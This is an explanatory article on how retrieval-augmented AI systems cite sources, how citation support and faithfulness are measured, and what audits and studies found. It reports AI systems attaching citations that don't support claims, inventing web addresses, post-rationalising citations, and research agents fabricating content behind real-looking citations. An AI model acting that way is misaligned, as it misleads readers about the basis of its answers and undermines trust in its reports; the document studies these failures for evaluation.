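# Answering from retrieved sources: citations, conflicting evidence and combined numbers

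## How a model answers from retrieved sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives documents from a search before it writes its answer to a question. Perplexity works this way, and so do general chatbots when web search is on. The answers usually carry citations, which are markers or links that point to a source. A citation implies that the reader could open the source and find the statement confirmed there. How far this is true depends on a series of steps, most of which the reader can't see.

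Developers adopted the method because a model's own knowledge stops when its training ends and is unreliable in places. The survey *Towards Agentic RAG with Deep Reasoning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three stages. Retrieval fetches material; integration removes duplicates, resolves conflicts and re-ranks what is left; and generation produces the answer. Traditional systems sometimes do very little integration. They add the retrieved documents to the question and pass everything to the model without resolving disagreements between the documents. Newer systems, such as the "Deep Research" products of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, work in a loop in which the model reads what it has found, identifies gaps and searches again.

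### From the query to the citation marker

Suppose, as a running example, that a user asks whether a regional grant for heat pumps has lowered people's heating bills. The model first turns the question into one or more search queries. The wording affects the results, since a query about "heat pump savings" will tend to return pages about savings and few about bills that rose.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a sequence of choices among three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of a sentence or two. A fetch returns the text of one page. The model alternates between searching and fetching until it stops and writes its answer. It can also answer from snippets alone, a failure that Yu and colleagues call surface-level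 skimming. A fetch can fail because the link is dead, the site blocks automated visitors or the content is a video.

Even when a fetch succeeds, the model may receive less than the full page. Extraction software can flatten a table or lose a footnote, and many systems split long documents into passages and pass on only those that best match the query. From here on, "retrieved source" means the document or passage that reached the model's input. A citation usually links to the whole page, so a reader who follows it may see text the model never received.

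The model then generates its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Systems add citation markers in two main ways, neither of which records where a statement came from. Some instruct the model to write the markers itself, so the model predicts each marker just as it predicts the words around it. Others add citations afterwards by searching for a passage that matches a sentence already written.

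### What a search rank measures

A search engine ranks results by their estimated relevance to the query. Older methods estimate relevance from the words a passage shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. Newer methods use a neural network to turn the query and each passage into vectors (long lists of numbers), and score each passage by how closely its vector points in the same direction as the query's. Web search engines also use signals such as how many sites link to a page and how recent it is.

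Some of these signals correlate loosely with reliability, but none of them measures whether a statement is true. A page that repeats a popular error in the user's own words can easily outrank a page that corrects it in technical vocabulary.

Rank also does not measure how well a source supports a particular claim in the answer, because the search engine orders the results before the answer exists. It can score the regional energy agency's page against the query about heat pump grants, but not against a sentence the model has yet to write. A page that is highly relevant to the query may contain nothing about bills. Establishing support requires a second comparison, between the finished claim and the passage. Rank can still influence the answer, and Yu and colleagues list over-reliance on early or prominent sources among the failures of research agents.

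### Parametric memory

A model's parametric memory is what it knows from training, as opposed to what it reads in its input. The term comes from the model's parameters, the many numbers that training adjusts and that store this knowledge. Retrieval adds to parametric memory, but the model still needs what it learned in training, such as grammar and what a heat pump is, to understand the sources.

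The same store also holds facts, half-facts and plausible guesses about the subject of the question, so when the sources leave a gap, the model may fill it from there. Yu and colleagues call one version of this synthesis hallucination. It occurs when a report has to fill a certain structure, the retrieved pages lack a piece of it, and the model supplies that piece from parametric knowledge. They built their list of failures by reading a sample of execution logs, and ran their experiments on agents based on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Mirothinker-30b and Step-3.5-Flash. Readers can use the list to decide which failures to look for, but not to estimate how often each one occurs in newer models.

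A fact from the model's training may be correct, but it looks the same on the page as one from a retrieved source. If a sentence contains both, a single citation at the end appears to support both.

### Splitting an answer into claims

To check an answer, researchers commonly break it into claims. A claim is the smallest statement that someone can check as true or false by itself. Suppose the energy agency's page contains this passage:

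> Among the 412 grant households that answered our survey, the average heating bill was 14% lower in the winter after installation than in the winter before.

And suppose the model writes the following, with a citation to that page after each sentence:

> The grant scheme, which opened in 2022, has cut heating bills by 14%. Most households were satisfied with the installation.

These two sentences hold at least four claims:

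1. The scheme opened in 2022.
2. The heating bills of grant households fell by 14%.
3. The scheme caused the fall.
4. Most households were satisfied with the installation.

The passage supports only the second of the four claims, and only if the grader overlooks the difference between all grant households and those that answered a survey. Counted by claims, the answer is one-quarter supported. A grader who counts sentences and accepts partial support would rate it one-half supported. Two studies can therefore publish quite different figures for the same system without either being wrong, and a percentage of "supported" statements means little unless the reader knows which unit was counted. Graders must also judge how finely to split the claims. A stricter grader might divide the second claim into the size of the fall, the period and the group of households.

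### Entailment models and LLM judges

People can compare claims with passages by hand, but a large study may involve many thousands of pairs, so most studies use one of two automatic tools.

An entailment model is a classifier that takes a passage and a claim and labels the claim as supported by the passage, contradicted by it or neutral. Developers train it on pairs that people have labelled. For the claim about satisfied households, a good entailment model should return "neutral", because the passage neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Such models are fast and use little compute, and some developers build them into the answering system itself. Li and colleagues cite work by Yoran and others (2024) that uses one to filter out unhelpful passages before the answering model responds. Entailment models are prone to error when the evidence is in a table or spread over several paragraphs,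 and when the claim differs slightly in scope from the passage.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. It receives the passage, the claim and written instructions, and returns a verdict, often with reasons. This makes it more flexible. Yu and colleagues, for example, used one to sort the failures in whole execution logs, after people had read a sample and drawn up the categories. But the verdict can change with the wording of the instructions. The judge may also pass a claim that the passage does not support because the claim agrees with the judge's own parametric memory.

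How much do such errors matter? Let *p* be the true share of unsupported claims, *a* the share of unsupported claims that the instrument misses, and *b* the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. The share it will report is

*m* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*.

For illustration, suppose an instrument misses 10% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones. If 20% of a model's claims are unsupported, the instrument flags 22% of all claims, which is close enough for most purposes. If only 2% are unsupported, it flags 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and most of the claims it flags are supported. So an instrument that is adequate for testing a weak model can give misleading results for a strong one. A careful study checks its instrument against human labels, preferably on answers from the models being tested.

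### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and parts of these bear on answering from sources.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and arranged it around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should be transparent about what they know and do not know, and should help users make their own decisions. The Spec still requires objectivity. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that a user may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish merely from what it thinks the user wants to hear. This would rule out favouring a search result because it seems to share the user's opinion.

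These requirements continue earlier ones in spirit. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi judges the revised document similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) already listed expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need for an informed decision among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors. An intermediate revision in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). This matters for retrieval because a question like "why did the grant cut bills?" presupposes the disputed point before the search begins.

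*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic introduced in January 2026, sets out the company's intentions for its Claude models. It classes search results as "conversational inputs", a category separate from the people and companies whose instructions Claude should weigh. Claude should use judgement about these inputs and treat low-quality or unreliable websites with scepticism. If a web page contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information about the page, not as orders. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, lists "calibrated" among the honesty traits that the constitution calls for, which means that the model's confidence should match how often it is right.

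More specific rules appear in the system prompts, the standing instructions that Anthropic places ahead of conversations in its apps. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), directs the model to answer from the results its tools return and to search again if those results are not relevant. The prompt of 1 September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), is stricter about facts, though a newer version has since followed it. Under this prompt, the model should say so when it states a specific figure, name or web address it cannot verify, and should admit that it does not know when it has no real basis for an answer. On contested political topics, it may withhold its own opinion and give a fair overview of the existing positions.

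That prompt has no rule about when or how to cite, though such rules may well exist elsewhere. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, noted that Anthropic had published the main prompts for the Claude 4 models but not the prompts for their tools, which he read in leaked form. Anthropic also leaves some of the checking to users, advising them on a help page to review the sources Claude cites when they work with web search results.

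All of this describes the companies' goals. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges something similar about its constitution. On its alignment blog, OpenAI put overall compliance with an earlier Spec at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover the whole Spec, so a model could score well and still cite sources badly.

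### Four questions about a cited answer

The heat pump answer can go wrong in four ways, and each needs its own test.

Citation support means that the cited passage backs the claim it is attached to. The model cited the agency's page for the statement that most households were satisfied, but the cited passage doesn't mention satisfaction, so the statement lacks citation support.

A citation is faithful only if the passage both supports the claim and influenced the model in making it. Suppose the agency's page does give 2022 as the opening year, further down, but the model learned the year in training and would have written it anyway. The page supports the claim, but the citation misrepresents where the claim came from. Citing a source for a statement the model did not derive from it is called post-rationalisation.

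*Are disagreements visible?* The search might also have returned a consumer association's study of the same households over the same two winters that put the fall at 5%. The two figures cannot both be right, so this is a source conflict. An answer that gives only the 14% resolves the conflict without telling the reader it exists, even though the citation for the 14% is good.

Saying that the grant "has cut heating bills" goes further than the evidence. The agency found that survey respondents' bills were lower in the winter after the grant than in the winter before. A milder second winter would also have lowered bills, so the comparison doesn't show that the grant caused the drop.

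## Does the cited source support the claim?

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a statement as "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies source passages with it and an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that the statement holds "according to" those passages. The statement "most households were satisfied with the installation", cited to the energy agency's page, fails this test because the page doesn't mention satisfaction.

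The definition allows inference. In the paper's main example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". A grader first adds the name and the album so that the reply makes sense by itself. The cited paragraph gives Harrison's date of birth and the month of release, but not his age. The reply still passes because a reader can do the subtraction. In a harder case, a passage lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the system cites it for the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the grader must know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions.

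Under this definition, support doesn't depend on whether the source is correct, so a claim copied accurately from a mistaken page is fully supported. A true claim is still unsupported if the cited page doesn't contain it.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea without human graders in a benchmark called ALCE. The benchmark splits an answer into sentences, each of which may cite up to three 100-word passages. The function φ(*P*, *s*) equals 1 if an entailment model finds that the passages *P* support the sentence *s*, and 0 if it does not.

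The citation recall of a sentence is 1 if the sentence has at least one citation and all its cited passages, joined together, support it. Otherwise it is 0. Citation precision applies to a single citation. It is 1 if the sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation *c* is irrelevant when both of these conditions hold:

- φ(*c*, *s*) = 0, so the passage does not support the sentence by itself;
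- φ(the other cited passages, *s*) = 1, so the sentence keeps its support when the citation is removed.

The benchmark averages recall over sentences and precision over citations. Suppose the answer about heat pumps has three sentences and four citations:

| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills in the surveyed grant households fell by 14%. | A, the survey results; B, the application form | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
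| The scheme opened in 2022. | C, the announcement of the opening | 1 | C: 1 |
| Most households were satisfied. | D, a list of approved installers | 0 | D: 0 |

Passage A fully supports the first sentence, and B adds no further support. C supports the second sentence, but D does not support the third. Recall is therefore 2/3, because two of the three sentences are supported, and precision is 2/4, because only two of the four passages, A and C, contribute support.

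With ChatGPT (a GPT-3.5 version from March 2023), citation recall was 73.6% and citation precision was 72.5% on ambiguous factual questions answered from Wikipedia. On "how" and "why" questions from a Reddit forum, about half of the answers lacked full support from the cited passages, for both ChatGPT and GPT-4. These scores are a poor measure of answer quality. Gao and colleagues showed that a system can get almost perfect citation scores by copying out the top search result and citing it, which is why the benchmark also measures fluency and correctness.

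Under this definition of precision, two passages that each fully support a sentence both count as precise, because people often cite redundant sources on purpose. But a passage that supports only half the sentence counts as irrelevant if another cited passage supports all of it. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that this rule penalises answers with many citations too heavily, and adds that some sentences need no citation.

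### Judging a citation against all the retrieved sources

ALCE scores citations using only the passages that the model cited. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes some scores too high and others too low. In one of its examples, a model's explanation of inertia cites a science-fiction film script. The script supports the explanation, so the citation gets full marks, even if a physics textbook was among the retrieved sources. Conversely, a passage that supports only part of a sentence scores zero, even when the search found nothing better and the passage would still help a reader check the sentence.

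CiteEval therefore changes what the grader sees. Where ALCE computes a sentence's score from the sentence and its cited passages, CiteEval computes

*r* = *f*(*C*; *S*, *R*, *Q*),

where *C* is the set of citations on the sentence, *S* is everything the search retrieved, *R* is the whole answer and *Q* is the user's question. The grader first decides where the sentence came from. If it merely repeats the question, reasons from earlier sentences or rests on parametric memory alone, no retrieved source could be cited for it, and CiteEval leaves it out of the score. For the remaining sentences, the grader proposes edits, such as deleting a misleading citation or adding a more credible one, and then gives a rating from 1 to 5.

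Human annotators applied this scheme to 1,200 answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models. They attributed 87.0% of sentences to the retrieved sources, and 62.0% of their ratings were the top mark. An automatic version of CiteEval had a correlation of 0.73 with the human sentence ratings, against 0.41 for ALCE-style recall. Some of that lead is expected because the annotators followed CiteEval's own guidelines. Still, a score of 0 or 1 leaves out much of what people notice about a citation.

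### The audit of Google's AI Overviews

Outsiders can't apply CiteEval in full to most commercial products, which show the sources they cited but not the others they retrieved. The broadest audit of such a product, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), compares claims with cited pages only. It covers the generated summaries that Google places above its search results. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, the researchers ran 55,393 searches taken from Google's lists of trending queries in 19 categories, all from one location in the United States and each in a fresh browser with no history.

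An overview appeared for 7,583 searches, or 13.7%. Searches phrased as questions produced one 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches. The software saved each overview with its citations (a median of eight per overview), then collected the text of the cited pages. It skipped YouTube, Reddit, Facebook and similar platforms, which block automated visitors.

A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, did the checking in two steps. It split each overview into claims that make sense by themselves, and then compared every claim with the full text of all the pages that the overview cited. Each claim received one of five labels:

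| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page contains the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels add up to 11.0%. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but a page it cited said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another named a Coachella ticket seller that none of its sources mentioned. Omission was about 2.6 times as common as contradiction.

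Of the 7,491 overviews with claims the checker could test, 41.9% had support for every claim, and 2.7% had support for fewer than half. Unsupported claims evidently cluster in certain overviews. If they were spread evenly, an overview of average length, about 13 claims, would have support for every claim only about 22% of the time (0.89^13).

Weather claims account for part of the clustering. Only 48.2% of claims in the climate category had support, mostly because Google took temperatures and forecasts from live data and the cited pages had changed by the time the software read them. Health had the highest rate, at 94.8%. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the cited sites averaged 0.73 and the ordinary first-page results 0.61, although the top three results scored slightly higher than the citations. But Xu and colleagues found that credibility and support were largely independent, so a reputable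 site's name next to a claim is little evidence that the claim is on the page.

The skipped platforms affect the headline figure. Of the claims labelled incorrect or omitted, 59.9% came from overviews that cited at least one such platform. If uncollected videos or posts supported all of those claims, the share of failures would drop from 11.0% to about 5.3%. The team's university repeats the advice to treat 11% as an upper limit (WashU, 2026).

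### Full and partial support

The audit's "vague" category suggests a difficulty that grows as the test gets stricter. A passage may support most of a claim but leave out one detail, and the reader cannot tell which one.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured this with medical questions. Fourteen models answered 222 questions about heart disease, blood pressure and diabetes, which GPT-4o-mini had written from four American clinical guidelines. Each model received the same guideline sections and was told to answer in two or three sentences, with a short word-for-word quotation attached to each claim. Software checked that each quotation appeared in the guideline. An LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read only the question, the claim sentence and the quotation, and decided whether the quotation supported all, part or none of the sentence.

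Most models quoted accurately. Claude Opus 5, for example, attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims. But among claims with a genuine quotation, the share that were fully supported ranged from 33.8% for Kimi K3 to 79.0% for GPT-5 mini. The share was 37.8% for Claude Opus 5, 76.9% for GPT-5.4 and 73.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When partially supported claims were also counted, the share was above 98% for 11 of the 14 models.

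In one typical case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the week. The week may still have come from the guideline text the model had read. The judge searched the sections Claude Opus 5 had read and found the missing evidence for 316 of 345 claims like this one. Including those raises the share of all the model's claims with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%.

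So the low strict scores mostly reflect quotations that are too short for the sentences they accompany. Sentence length also matters. Claude Opus 5 had full support for 59.3% of its claims in sentences under 25 words and 28.1% in sentences of 35 words or more. GPT-5.4 did better than Claude Opus 5 at every length. Changing one instruction to require that the quotation support every point of the claim raised strict support by an average of 11.3 percentage points.

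An incomplete quotation is still a problem for someone checking an answer, because they must open the guideline to find the rest. But it needs a different fix from a claim with no basis anywhere. A minority of the shortfalls were exaggerations, such as a recommendation stated more firmly than in the guideline, and those need separate tests.

### Earlier tests, and why the rates don't line up

The figures above look much better than early results. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people grade answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

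Two years later, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini and Grok-3, could identify the source of a news excerpt (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). The testers took excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the article in its first three results. The tools seldom declined when they couldn't answer accurately, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. Finding the source of a text is close to the reverse of checking whether a given source supports it, so these results can't be converted into a rate of citation support.

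*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to compare statements in research agents' reports, written in July 2025, with the pages they cited. The statements matched their sources 78.9% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 72.9% for Gemini's. The figure was 31.4% for o3, the model behind OpenAI's Deep Research, when it had a basic search tool and at most five tool calls. This suggests that the surrounding system can matter as much as the model.

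| Study | Systems | Unit | Evidence the grader could use | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Four search engines, 2023 | Sentence | Sources cited for that sentence | 51.5% |
| Gao and colleagues | ChatGPT, Wikipedia questions | Sentence | Up to three 100-word passages | 73.6% |
| Li and colleagues | OpenAI Deep Research, 2025 | Statement with a citation | The cited web page | 78.9% |
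| Xu and colleagues | Google AI Overviews, 2026 | Single claim | Every collected page the overview cited | 89.0%, including vague support |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 models, 2026 | Claim sentence with a genuine quotation | The quotation alone | 33.8–79.0% |

Some of the rise from 51.5% to 89.0% over three years may be progress, but the change from counting sentences to counting claims could alone account for a large part of it. If each claim has an 89% chance of support and a sentence contains three claims, all three will have support only about 70% of the time, assuming that the failures are independent. The audit also counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, which is more lenient than checking each sentence against its own citations. Some studies leave out sentences without a citation, while others count them as failures. The questions can differ too,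 and a search for the end time of the Oscars is easier to answer from a web page than a question about why something happens.

### References that don't exist

All these tests presuppose that there is a source to read. Sometimes there isn't one, because the model has made up the web address.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses in answers from ten systems by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of the addresses did not open. The team looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and classed it as stale if the archive held a copy and as invented if it didn't. By this measure, invented addresses made up 3.0% of the total for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search and 13.3% for the Deep Research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.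 The archive is incomplete, so some of the pages classed as invented may have existed.

The mix of stale and invented links is a clue to how a system works. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's Deep Research were stale, as one would expect if it had retrieved them from an ageing index. For four OpenAI models with search, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o Search Preview, none of the dead links had an archived copy.

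Invented addresses are easier to fix than missing support, since a program can detect them without understanding the page. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks links, and let them correct their answers. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 nano used the tool too, but kept producing addresses that the tool had already flagged. Paywalls, blocked access and similar obstacles left between 10% and 20% of the final links unclassified. A link that works may still not support the claim, as with the list of approved installers in the example above.

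### Citing while writing, or afterwards

A model that cites while it writes must choose each source based on the text so far. A system that adds citations afterwards can search for evidence for each sentence of the finished draft, but the draft may contain claims that no source supports.

A passage can be worded much like a sentence without supporting it. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from parametric memory, then attached the most similar passage to each sentence. The answers were nearly as correct as those written from retrieved passages (38.3% against 40.4% of the expected short answers), but citation recall was much lower (26.7% against 73.6%).

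More elaborate methods reverse the result. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared eight methods on four datasets, nearly all of them running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. They reported coverage, the share of the expected citations that appear in the answer, and correctness, which combines the precision and recall of the citations. The figures below are for the most advanced method of each type on the first two datasets and for the best reported correctness on FEVER, a set of claims for fact-checking:

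| Dataset | While writing: coverage / correctness | Afterwards: coverage / correctness |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 37% / 21% | 75% / 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% / 12% | 78% / 12% |
| FEVER | 27% / 94% | 74% / 75% |

Adding citations afterwards covered more of the expected sources on all three datasets. On FEVER it also made citations less accurate, so a system there has to trade accuracy against citing more often. The FEVER measures of correctness and coverage must be calculated over different sets, because if both used the same citations, a coverage of 27% would limit correctness to about 43%. On a fourth dataset, of scientific papers, the approaches performed almost equally.

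Retrieval made a bigger difference than whether the model cited while writing or afterwards. On FEVER, giving the model retrieved passages raised correctness from 27% to 77% when it cited while writing. Human graders judged that every claim was properly supported in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards, compared with 69% of answers with citations added during writing. It is unknown whether this ranking would hold for a much larger model. Citing afterwards also invites post-rationalisation, which none of these measures captures.

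### When agents pass summaries to one another

Research agents often divide the work. A searcher summarises web pages, and a researcher turns the summaries into notes with citations. An orchestrator then writes the report from the notes and may never see any of the original pages.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced unsupported sentences back through three open-source systems of this kind, using 20 research questions. An LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, compared each agent's sentences with what that agent had received. The judge separated invented content from three kinds of citation error: relying on material that arrived without a citation, dropping a citation, and keeping only some of the citations a sentence needs.

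Their examples show how an error can come to look more credible as it is passed along. In one, a search tool's summary included the claim that a new US Space Force office would share its tracking data with NASA and other partners, which appeared in none of the retrieved pages. The researcher repeated part of the claim and attached the addresses of real articles, and the orchestrator condensed the note accurately and kept the citations. In another, a researcher made up a set of commands for Google's cloud software and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator reduced the commands to a vague sentence about scheduling, which made the fabrication harder to spot.

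Compressing several documents at once did the most damage. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the snippets taken from single pages had a problem, compared with 62.0% of sentences in summaries of several pages and 70.8% in the researcher's notes. In MS-Agent, where GPT-5 nano summarised one page at a time, the figure was 0.9%. Differences in model strength confound these results. AI-Q ran GPT-5.2 as its orchestrator but the much smaller Nemotron Nano 30B as its researcher. TrajectoryKit, which used the small model gpt-oss-20b throughout, invented content at every stage, and citations supported only 7.1% of the report sentences that needed them. The rate was 58.7% for AI-Q and 28.5% for MS-Agent, where some citations pointed to internal notes that a reader could not open.

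Hirsch and colleagues attribute 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports to the orchestrator. That number partly reflects the method, which starts at the final report and stops at the first agent found at fault. If the researcher and the orchestrator both mishandled a sentence, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator.

Two small changes to AI-Q improved its citations. Replacing the researcher's notes with snippets from the cited pages raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by about as much. The gains in recall are promising but uncertain, because the test had 50 questions and the standard errors were three to four points.

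### How far judge error could move the rates

Nearly all the recent figures depend on a language model's verdicts, so errors in those verdicts matter. In the audit of AI Overviews, two people rechecked 100 verdicts, 20 for each label. They agreed with all 60 verdicts of "ambiguous", "incorrect" or "omitted". They found two mistakes among the 40 verdicts of "clear" or "vague", and both verdicts were too generous.

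Two mistakes in 40 could matter, because the clear and vague labels cover 89% of all claims. If 5% of those claims lacked support, the failure rate would be 11.0% + 0.05 × 89.0%, or about 15.5%. The mistakes may have been milder, such as a vague claim that passed as clear, which would not change the total. The check can't settle this with only 20 verdicts per label, since even a perfect score on 20 omitted claims is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. Given this uncertainty and the uncollected videos and posts, which could lower the rate to 5.3%, "roughly one claim in ten" is a fair reading and "11.0%" is too exact. The advice to treat 11% as an upper limit accounts for the missing pages but not for a lenient judge.

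Splitting text into claims also adds uncertainty. In a sample of 100 overviews, this step missed about one fact in six, and nobody knows whether the missed facts had better or worse support than the rest.

The medical study offers a more direct test, because Zhang and colleagues had other judges grade the same answers. GPT-5 mini gave results close to those of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Grok 4.3 scored every model lower, by between 5 and 20 percentage points. Under Grok, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 73.5% to 53.6%, and Claude Opus 5 from 37.8% to 29.6%. Human grading suggested higher scores instead, as one grader found full support for 4 of the 30 claims that DeepSeek had marked as partial. If that proportion held for Claude Opus 5, its score would rise to about 46%. All three AI judges ranked the same four models highest, in the same order, and Kimi K3 last, so the broad ranking is much more reliable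 than any single percentage.

Judges are even less reliable at finer distinctions. In the study of research agents, the judge had to choose among six labels, and its choice matched the human label for 76% of 50 sentences. That is enough agreement to show that citation errors are common in these systems, but the judge's mistakes could easily account for a difference of a few points between two types of error.

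## Did the model use the source it cites?

A citation can have full support and still be post-rationalised, like the one for a date that the model already knew from training.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) introduced the concept of citation faithfulness. They call a citation correct if the cited document supports the claim, and faithful only if that document was also retrieved and had a causal effect on the claim.

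In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany. Document 1 contains the same fact, and document 2 describes Berlin as having the best nightlife. Citing document 1 is faithful if the model took the answer from it. If the model answered from its training and then looked for a matching document, the same citation is correct but post-rationalised. If the model cites document 2 because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is post-rationalised and wrong.

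Systems that write an answer first and search for citations afterwards are unfaithful by design, since the later search cannot have affected the answer. A model that cites as it writes can produce the same text whether it used the source or added the citation to justify an answer it already had. Researchers therefore change the input and check whether the answer or the citation changes.

### The planting probe

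If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text elsewhere should not move it as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues built a probe on this idea. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and one of their cases shows how it works:

1. The model receives five passages and the question of who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It names Heath Ledger and cites passage 1, an article about Ledger that mentions the role.
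2. The researchers copy four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4. This is the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and it mentions neither Ledger nor the film.
3. The model answers the question again. It gives almost the same sentence but now cites passage 4, although the article about Ledger is still in its input.

The four planted words don't identify Ledger's role, so passage 4 still doesn't support the claim. The model evidently cited it because of the matching words.

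This is good evidence about how the model picks a citation marker, but weaker evidence about where the answer came from. The model could have read Ledger's name in passage 1 both times and attached the marker carelessly. Khan and Bhuyan mention that a model told to answer from the passages might also be following its instructions when it cites passage 4, because the planted words are in that passage. They have not checked by hand how often each explanation applies.

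### Where the 57% comes from

The original study tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to give answers with citations. Its best-known result is that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues planted words in three kinds of passage, and the 57% belongs to one of them:

| Passage that received the planted words | Answers that repeated the original statement | Answers that cited the planted passage for it |
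|---|---|---|
| A random passage, retrieved for another question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The 57% figure is how often deliberate attempts to mislead the model succeeded under the most favourable of three conditions, not the share of citations in ordinary answers that are unfaithful. It excludes about a third of the attempts, in which the second answer no longer contained the original statement. Counting those as failures would lower the rate to 39% (273 of 702).

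Command R+ often cites several documents for one statement, which makes the result harder to interpret. In the study's example, the model cites two documents for the statement that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. After the words "Carl Weathers" are pasted into a speech by Richard Nixon, the model keeps both citations and adds the speech as a third. The third citation is clearly spurious, but that is weak evidence about whether the first two were faithful.

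### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so a planted passage had to displace the original one. They also asked how often the model would have cited the passage without the planted words. Their measure subtracts that rate:

Attr = *P*(cite | planted) − *P*(cite | control).

In the main version of the experiment, the planted words go into a passage that the model did not cite. The control removes those words, which restores the original input exactly. Because the model always chose its most probable next token, it repeats its original answer. The control rate must therefore be zero, and the planted words cause the entire raw rate.

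| Dataset | Type of source | Claims whose citation moved | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

On the three Wikipedia datasets, about one citation in eight moved. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth, so a rate from one dataset doesn't describe a model well. The difference may be due to RAGTruth's web text or its longer answers, and the experiment can't separate the two.

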